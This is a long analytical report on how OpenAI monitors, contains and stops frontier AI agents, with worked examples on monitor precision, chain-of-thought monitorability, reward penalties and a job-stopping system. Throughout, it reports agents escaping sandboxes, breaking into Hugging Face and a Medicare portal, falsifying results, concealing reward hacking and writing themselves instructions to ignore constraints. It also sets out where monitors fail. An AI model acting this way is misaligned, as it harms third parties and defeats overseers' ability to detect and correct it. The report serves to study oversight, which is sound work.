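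The system also compares alignment reports across cases to find recurring patterns. This might have helped before the break-in, when OpenAI did not connect the separate warnings from May and June.

High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. The full delay also depends on how often the reviewing model checks a run. For the most advanced RL runs and internal Codex traffic, it checks at the end of each turn and at each compaction, and OpenAI is moving to intervals of at most 30 minutes. With a check every 30 minutes, an action would wait 15 minutes on average to be reviewed. If the alert then took another 15 minutes, people would learn of the action after about half an hour on average, and after 45 minutes at worst. An agent could do a lot of damage to the billing program in that time. But many of the runs in the previous sections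 went wrong over hours or days, and an alert after half an hour would have helped a great deal in those cases.

OpenAI also runs a version of the system on some customers' use of its most capable models. This version doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that this external monitoring takes significant computing power.

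### Why one monitor is not enough

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. In this example all the numbers are invented. Suppose that agents complete a million sessions, and something serious happens in ten of them. The monitor detects 90% of the serious cases and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. It produces nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alerts that are right, called the *precision*, is

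9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

At 20 minutes each, checking all the alerts would take one person about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks. By then most of the serious cases would be long over, and the person might well have stopped reading carefully, as Claude Code's users seem to do after approving many requests.

Now add a second stage that keeps 95% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones. The precision becomes

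(9 × 0.95) / (9 × 0.95 + 1,000 × 0.01) = 8.55 / 18.55 ≈ 46%

A person would have about 19 alerts to check, which takes around six hours, and nearly half would be real. But the whole system would detect 85.5% of serious cases instead of 90%. A third stage that keeps 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones would raise precision to about 89% and lower the detection rate to about 81%. Every stage discards some real cases, so it makes sense for the first one to be as sensitive as OpenAI's probes.

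The second stage can remove so many false alarms only if it can tell them from real ones. If it were the same model reading the same text, it would probably make the same mistakes and leave most of the false alarms in place. OpenAI's later layers have more information. The investigating agent sees the earlier history, and layer 3 sees records that the monitored agent didn't write.

Precision also falls when models behave better. If only one session in the million were serious, the two-stage system would still produce about ten false alarms but on average less than one true alert, so its precision would be about 8%. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to assume that the next alert is false too, so an improvement in the models could make a team less vigilant.

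Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every alert, so only alerts about the most advanced training can wake someone at night. Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. If many of those alerts were false, the safeguard would stop a lot of harmless work.

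OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of Sol's advantage comes from instructions optimised for Sol. It did not publish detection rates with the October description, so outsiders can't use measured rates in the calculation above.

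### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's best reported result for the new monitoring comes from replaying the behaviour recorded during the July break-in with its current monitors switched on. In the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop them.

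Recorded behaviour is a better test of the monitors than OpenAI's earlier replay with its long-running research model, because the recording always contains the misconduct. In the replay, the model did not always misbehave again. The monitors were also at roughly the same level as the model they were checking, since OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

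But the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. OpenAI expanded its monitoring because of this incident and knew in detail what had happened, so even if it didn't adjust the monitors to these transcripts, it was testing them on the case it had studied most. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had never seen. OpenAI does have one real detection, from September, when the monitors flagged an escape during training within 15 minutes.

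The replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert. Responders had let the evaluation continue after the genuine warning of 27 June. A monitor that quotes the agents' own reasoning would have given them a much clearer picture than a network tool did, but they might still have had trouble if the alert had arrived among dozens of others. Judging this would require knowing how many false alarms the same monitors raise in an ordinary week of hacking tests, where breaking into systems is the task.

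OpenAI's figure of "more than 30 hours" is hard to reconcile with the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the new runs reached the internet around midnight on 7 July and first got into Hugging Face users' accounts on 10 July, at least two days later. OpenAI's figure may be a cautious lower bound, or OpenAI may have counted from a later escape. On either timeline, the alert would have come well before the break-in.

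### Why a flagged run keeps its reward

When a monitor fires during training, OpenAI deliberately leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data, rather than lowering the reward to teach the model not to misbehave.

A small example shows the danger. Suppose that an agent porting the billing program in training earns 1 point if all the tests pass. An honest attempt earns 0.3 on average because the task is hard, while copying the expected answers always earns 1. The developer now sets the reward to zero whenever a monitor catches the agent cheating. If the agent writes openly about its plan, the monitor catches it 90% of the time, and if the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the plan, only half the time. The average rewards are:

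- Cheating openly: 0.1
- Working honestly: 0.3
- Cheating without writing about it: 0.5

Penalizing a model in training for cheating that a monitor detects makes honest work score better than open cheating. But hidden cheating scores best, so training pushes the model towards cheating in ways the monitor doesn't detect. OpenAI saw this in earlier research, where agents kept exploiting their rewards and concealed it in their reasoning.

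The penalty would work if the monitor were perfect, because hidden cheating would also go unrewarded. Real monitors are imperfect, so the developer has to choose between using the chain of thought in training and being able to trust it afterwards. OpenAI's monitors also run asynchronously, so training continues without waiting for each investigation to finish.

The drawback of the present rule is that training keeps rewarding the misconduct until someone fixes the cause. A monitor might flag a run like the one in which OpenAI's research model changed a machine's clock, but the model would still keep its reward. OpenAI tries to deal with this by improving the systems that assign rewards so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. A grader that detects the changed clock penalises the action itself, so the model gains less by leaving the action out of its reasoning.

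The separation may not be complete, though. If developers repair the tasks or change the training in response to what the monitors find, the findings still affect which models they produce. If they always drop the versions with the most flags, they may gradually select for models whose misconduct is harder to detect. This effect is probably much weaker than that of a direct penalty on millions of training examples, but it grows as a developer relies more on its monitors to decide which training run to keep.

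### What Astra no longer writes down

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" from the previous model in *chain-of-thought monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. The Stack covered this on the day of the release under the headline *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

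OpenAI measured this by asking a second model, the monitor, questions about what Astra had done. The questions covered influence (such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer), method (such as which steps Astra took to solve a mathematics problem) and result (such as whether Astra had hacked its reward). OpenAI knew the right answer to each question. It gave the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or the full context.

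The score combines two rates. The *true positive rate* is the share of real cases that the monitor recognises, and the *true negative rate* is the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. OpenAI calls the score g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of the two rates, so in its basic form it is

g-mean² = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

A monitor that correctly classifies 90% of real cases and 90% of the others scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero because, although it catches every real case, it clears none of the others.

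Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its chain of thought at most reasoning lengths. The same was true from the full context, which OpenAI's working monitors use. Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone, but part of that gain is misleading. In one test, it scored better because it was worse than Sol at hiding a violation, although it tried to hide it just as much.

Most of the decline comes from Astra producing shorter reasoning, and more often none at all, which gives the monitor less evidence. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of the same length, most of the gap closed. The gap remained in tests on destructive actions and on some health questions. There, something in the task had demonstrably influenced Astra's answers, but Astra gave a seemingly unrelated explanation in its reasoning. Astra also sometimes described a forbidden shortcut in milder words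 than Sol used. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate, but it makes the reasoning harder to interpret.

The UK AI Security Institute tested two abilities that might explain the change. The first was solving maths problems without writing out reasoning. The institute estimated Astra's 50% time horizon on these problems at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of them in training. The second was *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as to write only in lower case. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%, though Astra's control weakened over longer reasoning. The institute had little time, did not test Astra as an agent, and made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall.

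Both abilities are useful in themselves, which makes the trend hard to reverse. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning answers faster and at lower cost. But higher scores on either ability make a model harder to monitor. If a model doesn't need to write down a plan, the monitor can't read it, and if a model can shape its reasoning at will, the text may not reflect how it reached its decision. Astra succeeded more often than Sol when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, but it showed no ability to hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text.

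OpenAI doesn't fully know why the change was so large. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and that changes in the model's architecture were not responsible. Unlike in earlier models, controllability rose during Astra's RL training, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Some outside researchers suspected the architecture, after reports that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, in which a model processes the same text several times before writing anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If OpenAI is right that the cause is mostly greater ability, other developers' models should show the same decline.

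### Fewer flags from a less monitorable model

OpenAI still released Astra because its tests suggested that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol does. One of these tests used 54,218 tasks from real internal Codex traffic. OpenAI restarted each conversation partway through with both models, had another model simulate the results of their commands, and had its monitor rate their actions from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra used a service's secret credential to read Slack messages without asking first.

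The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times at level 3 or above. Neither model reached level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI's monitors have given that rating only in false alarms or artificial tests. Minor flags, at levels 1 and 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, although the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials.

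A monitor counted these flags, and Astra gives monitors less to read, so fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or the same amount with more of it undetected. A rough calculation suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions, Sol committed about 81. If Astra also committed 81, the monitor caught only 34 of them, or about 42%. The detection rate would then have fallen by more than half, which is unlikely for the many severe actions, such as deleting data, that a monitor can flag from the action alone. The count is much weaker evidence about subtler misconduct, such as deliberately doing research badly.

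Another weakness of the simulation is that the models may have suspected it was a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. The improvement remained after excluding tasks in which either model showed such signs, but this check again depends on what the models write down. A model that writes less could suspect a test more often without OpenAI knowing.

OpenAI concludes that a model's own alignment has to be the main protection, with monitoring as an extra layer and a source of information about how models behave. It expects that if later models declined in the same way, it would soon be significantly less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The company is trying to reverse the rise in controllability and looking into methods that read a model's activations or train it to confess. It says it will not accept a further decline "beyond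 a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It hasn't said what the limit is, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the next model has crossed it.

This conclusion is partly circular. OpenAI relies on alignment because monitoring is getting weaker, but much of its evidence about alignment comes from monitors and from the models' written reasoning. Behavioural tests that check only what the model did, such as whether it entered a forbidden system, avoid part of this problem. Activation probes might avoid more of it because they don't depend on what a model writes. But OpenAI doesn't yet know how well probes detect new kinds of misbehaviour, and in the present system a model that reads text still reviews what a probe flags.

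### Monitoring at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also use activation probes as the first stage of their deployed defences against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get harmful help from a model. The probes gave strong protection at a small fraction of the cost of having a language model read everything. This supports OpenAI's decision to put probes first, but only on grounds of cost, because a probe that recognises a request for a weapon won't necessarily recognise an agent that uses a colleague's password to finish a legitimate task.

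Anthropic's auto mode is closer to OpenAI's monitoring, because it checks what Claude does on its own initiative. Its classifier checks each action before it runs, so it can prevent harm that OpenAI's asynchronous monitor would only report. But the classifier isn't given the agent's prose or the results of its commands, whereas OpenAI's reviewing model gets both, along with the chain of thought. A developer could use both approaches, with a narrow check that blocks dangerous commands and a broader one that looks for bad patterns over several hours.

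Anthropic has also searched whole runs in stages. When it reviewed old transcripts for past incidents, an automatic filter selected about 1.9% of them for Claude to read. Such a search may happen long after an incident. Anthropic learned of the January break-in about seven months later, while OpenAI now aims to learn of incidents within half an hour. A late search can still find patterns that no single alert would reveal, and it can use a better monitor than was available during the run.

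The OpenAI researcher who answered readers in March thought other laboratories' monitoring was behind in resources, coverage and capability. This is a competitor's opinion, and no published test has compared the three companies' monitors on the same transcripts.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have an interest in keeping the chain of thought readable. In 2025, researchers from the three companies signed a joint statement that called it a valuable safety tool and urged developers to preserve it. Developers can easily damage its readability by accident. Anthropic later disclosed in a risk report that it had mistakenly put pressure on some of its models' reasoning during training. OpenAI tries to avoid such pressure by leaving flagged rewards unchanged.

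## Containing, stopping and restarting models

A monitor can report that an agent has left its sandbox, but separate safeguards are needed to limit what the agent can reach and to end the run. OpenAI has rebuilt both kinds of protection since the Hugging Face break-in, twice pausing the training of its newest models to do so.

### Different protections at different stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI can't be confident of a model's alignment while still training it, so in the research stage it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what the model can reach.

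Staff have to loosen those restrictions once they use the model for practical work. They can then give it wider access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's summary of the post. OpenAI now depends more on the model's alignment, controls built into the surrounding systems, and real-time monitoring. It is particularly concerned about models getting around security restrictions or sending confidential data where it shouldn't go.

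The agent that ports the billing program would go through the same change. In training, it would practise on a copy of some program, with no outside connection, so it couldn't upload customer records even if it tried. In real use, it would need to reach real systems. The company would have to rely partly on the agent to follow its instructions, and partly on controls such as a password that opens only one database.

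Developers can sensibly widen a model's access as evidence of good behaviour accumulates, but that evidence comes from a setting unlike the one the model will enter next. A model may have behaved well in a sealed sandbox because it had few chances to do anything else. OpenAI had to pause its long-running research model in the spring or early summer because staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. The safety reviews are also internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

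### Training without the internet

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it trains its most capable models without access to the live internet. It bases the policy on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. Many systems run by other people could not withstand a determined attack by such a model. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI now also requires the limits on an agent to hold even against sustained and sophisticated attempts by the agent to get past them.

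OpenAI replaced the internet with what it calls an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents can still use browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. In July, a fault in one workload or shared service was enough to let an agent reach the internet. Since August, OpenAI has designed its network so that one such fault should no longer allow this.

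The policy makes some skills harder to teach. OpenAI accepts that a live connection is useful for teaching a model to browse and use web services, and many of its recent models power agents such as Dots, which do this for customers. It says training and "most evaluation" don't need the live internet. This is plausible for reading and searching, since a saved page contains the same text. It is harder to save a website that responds to what the agent does, such as an airline's booking form with changing prices. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* mentions simulated environments as well as saved pages, but somebody has to build a simulation for each kind of site. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, which relays a TechCrunch article, notes that nobody knows how well this training will work compared with training on the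 open web.

Training offline can also make some tasks impossible by accident. A saved copy of the web is always incomplete, so it may lack the answer to a question that anyone could answer online. The spreadsheet task that needed Google Drive in May was impossible for a similar reason. A developer that trains offline therefore has to check that each task can be solved with the saved pages, or reward an agent for reporting that the task can't be solved.

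Offline training might also make a model quicker to assume that everything around it is simulated, as Anthropic's models did in some of their break-ins. This is only a guess, but a developer could test it by training one copy of a model offline and another with limited live access, then comparing how they treat real systems.

The lost time is easier to establish, though no easier to measure. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted by UNN said isolation is difficult because training runs need many different resources and tools, and thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments. Each change is another chance to get a setting wrong.

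Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, considered a more drastic step, separating data centres from the internet altogether. He said research teams would practically have to work inside the data centres, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world". He called this a huge overhead and was not sure the security benefit would justify it for a company acting alone. OpenAI isolates its computing clusters with network and cloud controls, which presumably involves much less overhead but works only if the controls are set up correctly.

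OpenAI plans to keep the policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company didn't say what those safeguards would be. Anthropic also recently began restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express.

### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI made its policy of training offline public on 23 October, but the policy had already failed once, in September, when a model got out. The company's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, describes the model as finding a way outside the offline world.

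The model was an internal research model in training. Its task was to find information about a person from biographical details and clues in a public blog post. Its search tool, which was supposed to use only saved pages, returned irrelevant results. The model then wrote code to query other search engines directly. When that failed, it reached a public chatbot through an error in the network settings. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, published by India.com, relays these details from OpenAI's incident report.

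OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was much faster than in July, when OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible for the break-in until a week after it ended.

The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to OpenAI, as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff shut the run down manually about two and a half hours later. If those hours began when a person started reviewing the alert, the run continued for up to 168 minutes after the escape, and about 90% of that time was after the review began.

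OpenAI's August rule, under which staff pause a run unless they can dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, should have prevented most of this delay. If this alert counted as severe, the run should have ended no later than about 45 minutes after the escape, roughly two hours before it did. Perhaps the staff saw that the run was still going and assumed it was allowed to. An automatic stop can make people less likely to act themselves, so it has to be clear to them when the stop has failed.

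OpenAI had approved the run based on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It relied on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first was wrong, because the model reached the internet, but monitoring did detect it. The argument also depended on someone or something stopping the run soon after the alert.

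The value of a monitor depends heavily on that step. Let e be the chance that a run escapes, d the chance that the monitor detects an escape, and s the chance that a detected run stops promptly. The chance of an escape that nobody stops in time is

e × (1 − d × s)

Suppose that one run in 1,000 escapes and the monitor detects 90% of escapes. If detected runs always stop promptly, there is one uncontrolled escape in 10,000 runs. If they stop promptly only half the time, the rate rises to 5.5 in 10,000, even though the sandbox and the monitor are unchanged.

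After ending the affected run, OpenAI decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to continue training the model that had escaped, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

Accounts differ on the date. IANS and Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, give 2 September. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, India.com's account of the incident report and ITHome's summary of the November post all give 20 September. 2 September is almost certainly an error, perhaps from a missing zero.

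### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as an RL experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task, and the job's code requests an ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
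3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue, and only then produces output.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a researcher sends Control Room an instruction with the job's ID.
5. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

OpenAI checks a job's permission at inference. Its researchers write many kinds of job and change them often, so a stop function inside each job would work only if every researcher built it correctly. Inference passes through far fewer systems, which are central and uniform. Once Control Room withdraws a job's permission, the job can't get more output from the model, even if its code is faulty.

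OpenAI says a job stops making progress within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction to stop it. The delay comes from a cache that briefly stores recent permissions, because the engines handle too many requests to check each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds don't include detecting the problem or deciding what to do about it. In September, a person began reviewing the alert up to 18 minutes after the escape. Control Room would have given the reviewer a reliable way to stop the run, but it would not have shortened that delay, and the reviewer would still have had to decide to use it. Monitors can now send the stop instruction themselves, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. This removes the human delay but stops some harmless jobs when the monitor is wrong.

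Control Room also stops only the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the underlying research process may keep running after the job has lost its permission. For example, if the billing agent had already started a script that deleted old invoices, the script could finish without the model. So the sandbox still has to limit what such a script can do.

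One instruction covers all the models and engines that use the same job ID. If OpenAI had registered the July evaluation as one job, staff could have stopped tens of thousands of agents at once. With a separate job for each task, they would first have had to work out which jobs to stop, which would have been difficult when agents on different tasks were working together.

If Control Room breaks down, whether through a fault or an attack, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. This is called *failing closed*. If the engines accepted requests during an outage, agents could keep going indefinitely by disabling the system meant to stop them. They might even do this by accident, since in early July OpenAI's agents brought down an internal service just by using it so heavily. But failing closed means every outage also stops legitimate research. If Control Room were available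 99.9% of the time, researchers would lose about 43 minutes a month.

The Insider reports that failing closed applied first to research on frontier models, with other research to follow within days. OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system, because Control Room can't block a job that doesn't request permission. Control Room doesn't cover the models that customers use, which run on more centralised systems that already had a way to take a model down.

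CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms. The design convincingly addresses the failed automatic stop in September. It is harder to predict whether staff will use it quickly, because they hesitated over genuine alerts in both June and September.

### The pauses compared

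Developers have used the word "pause" for quite different measures since July:

| Developer | What it stopped or held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | From July, with each workload resuming separately |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
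| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |

OpenAI first made an emergency stop, immediately after it discovered its part in the break-in. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided for each workload whether it could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first, and in mid-August many workloads involving Astra were still waiting to move.

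During the two-week pause in August, OpenAI strengthened and tested its research environments and began monitoring more of them. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The condition for restarting mostly concerned the model's environment.

For its largest planned run, OpenAI also wanted more evidence about the model, so it used smaller runs and evaluations to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. The August post doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. The run started on 28 August, ten days after the company announced the hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September. Smaller runs are a reasonable way to find problems with less compute, but they can miss behaviour that develops later, as probing did in the research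 model behind most of the July attack.

The September pause had the most specific condition for restarting. OpenAI wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions, and to have teams of its own agents attack the system again. It needed the second step because closing a single gap had not been enough in July, when the agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. ITHome reports that the pause lasted 11 days, but OpenAI stopped the affected run first and the others later, so some work paused for less time. Including the August pause, OpenAI stopped training some of its newest models for up to 25 days in less than three months.

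OpenAI itself decided that it had met these conditions. It has since set aside computing power for continuous testing by its own agents. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

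Anthropic chose what to pause mainly by the kind of task. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations in July and described the wider pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Choosing by task made sense because all its known break-ins had happened in hacking tests. The obvious condition for running those tests again is to cut them off from the internet.

This kind of pause disrupts less than stopping all work with the strongest models, but the developer has to know which environments are dangerous. OpenAI's September escape happened during a search task, which few people would have listed as a high-risk environment. OpenAI then chose what to pause mainly based on how capable the model was.

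OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release, and in November cited it as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a release protects customers from such a model, but it doesn't reduce the risk during training and testing. The July break-in and the September escape both involved research models in OpenAI's own environments.

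### Safety cases for training

On 29 September, two days before restarting training, OpenAI published a first set of guidelines for making RL training safer. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases.

The alignment measures are meant to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. OpenAI recommends that both agents and people check the training data, and that developers adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. It also recommends that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they would stop. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning.

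For containment, developers should repeatedly test the sandbox, the systems around it and every service the model could reach, including the store of saved web pages. The tests need repeating because a sandbox that contained an earlier model may not contain one that has just become more capable. Developers should use versions of the model from the training run itself as attackers in these tests, after analysing whether this is safe.

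The monitoring should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert a person on call, and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. OpenAI also recommends keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, such as accounts that allow each record to be written only once. Such storage doesn't ensure that a transcript was accurate when it was written, which was the problem in July, when agents falsified the results of some of their own actions.

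OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new and complex behaviour. Aircraft engineers can use years of records on parts that behave much as they did before, but evidence from one AI model may apply poorly to the next, especially if the next is more persistent or harder to monitor.

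A safety case also requires more than a list of good practices. For the billing agent's training, it might start with the claim that the agent can't reach any customer's records. The developer would then list everything the claim depends on, such as correct network settings and the absence of real passwords in the sandbox, and give evidence for each. In September, OpenAI assumed that its network restrictions worked, but a single wrong setting meant they didn't. OpenAI's safety cases have since included attacks by agents with large computing budgets, which test such assumptions directly.

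The September guidelines apply only to RL training, so they don't cover internal or external deployment, or evaluations like the one in which the Hugging Face break-in happened. Control Room fills some of this gap, because OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations. Neither covers employees' everyday use of a model, although that is when OpenAI gives the model access to Slack, the company's code and the live internet.

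## What developers disclose and what outsiders can check

OpenAI decides for itself whether a safety case is good enough, and much of what outsiders know about its models' failures comes from what the company has chosen to disclose. In June 2026, one of its agents broke into an Australian government website. The Australian government learned of the break-in from OpenAI in September.

### The Medicare portal

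An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails and messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 18 June San Francisco time, early on 19 June in Australia, it got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, and saved a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

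After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched old runs for misconduct and discovered the breach. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at its public address for security tip-offs. The agency's staff saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

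By Australian dates, the email arrived 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days. Better monitoring can help a developer discover a breach sooner, but it doesn't shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information is incomplete.

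Waiting for the facts made little sense because the portal was still vulnerable while OpenAI investigated. The agency could check the weakness itself, and did so within five days of receiving the email. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without that email. The Australian side was not especially quick either, as the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The agency's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

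OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By the time of the inquiry hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

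### From counts to rates

OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour on 16 September. In one, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to disregard its normal constraints and put them in the summaries that carry its work forward. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing but warned that its six reports don't indicate how often misalignment occurs.

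To estimate a rate, outsiders would need three more numbers. If a developer finds k cases in n runs, its monitors cover a share c of the runs, and they detect a share d of the cases in those, the true rate is roughly

k / (n × c × d)

If the monitors covered 85% of runs and detected 60% of the cases in those runs, the 27 detected cases would imply a true total of about 53. That would be one in 19,000 runs if there were a million runs, but one in 190 if there were only 10,000. The first rate would justify better monitoring, while the second might be a reason to stop using the model.

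The largest published count of loss-of-control incidents comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

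OpenAI reviewed "billions" of old runs. If all 80 cases came from one billion runs, the rate would be one in 12.5 million. That low rate could be misleading, because many of the runs may have given the agent no way to reach an outside system, or no reason to try. The rate should be based only on runs in which an agent met a restriction and could have got past it. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 searched runs has the same limitation.

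Detection rates are available for some safeguards, such as Anthropic's auto mode, but OpenAI's October description of how it monitors whole runs gave none.

Severity ratings also depend on what an organization counts as serious. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low in impact because it found no evidence that anyone's records had been exposed. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called it "utterly unacceptable", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Both can be right, since Services Australia was rating the damage and Marles was judging the conduct. OpenAI's severity ratings for Codex are based on how strongly a reasonable user would object, so readers can learn little from them about the effect on someone outside the company.

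Near misses are useful because they are probably more common than harm and can reveal a weakness earlier. The agent's failed attempt on the health institute was a near miss that became public because the same agent then succeeded elsewhere. OpenAI did disclose its September escape, which harmed nobody as far as the company reported. A count of genuine alerts that ended a run in time would be more informative than a few chosen examples. Control Room could provide that count because it records every job it stops.

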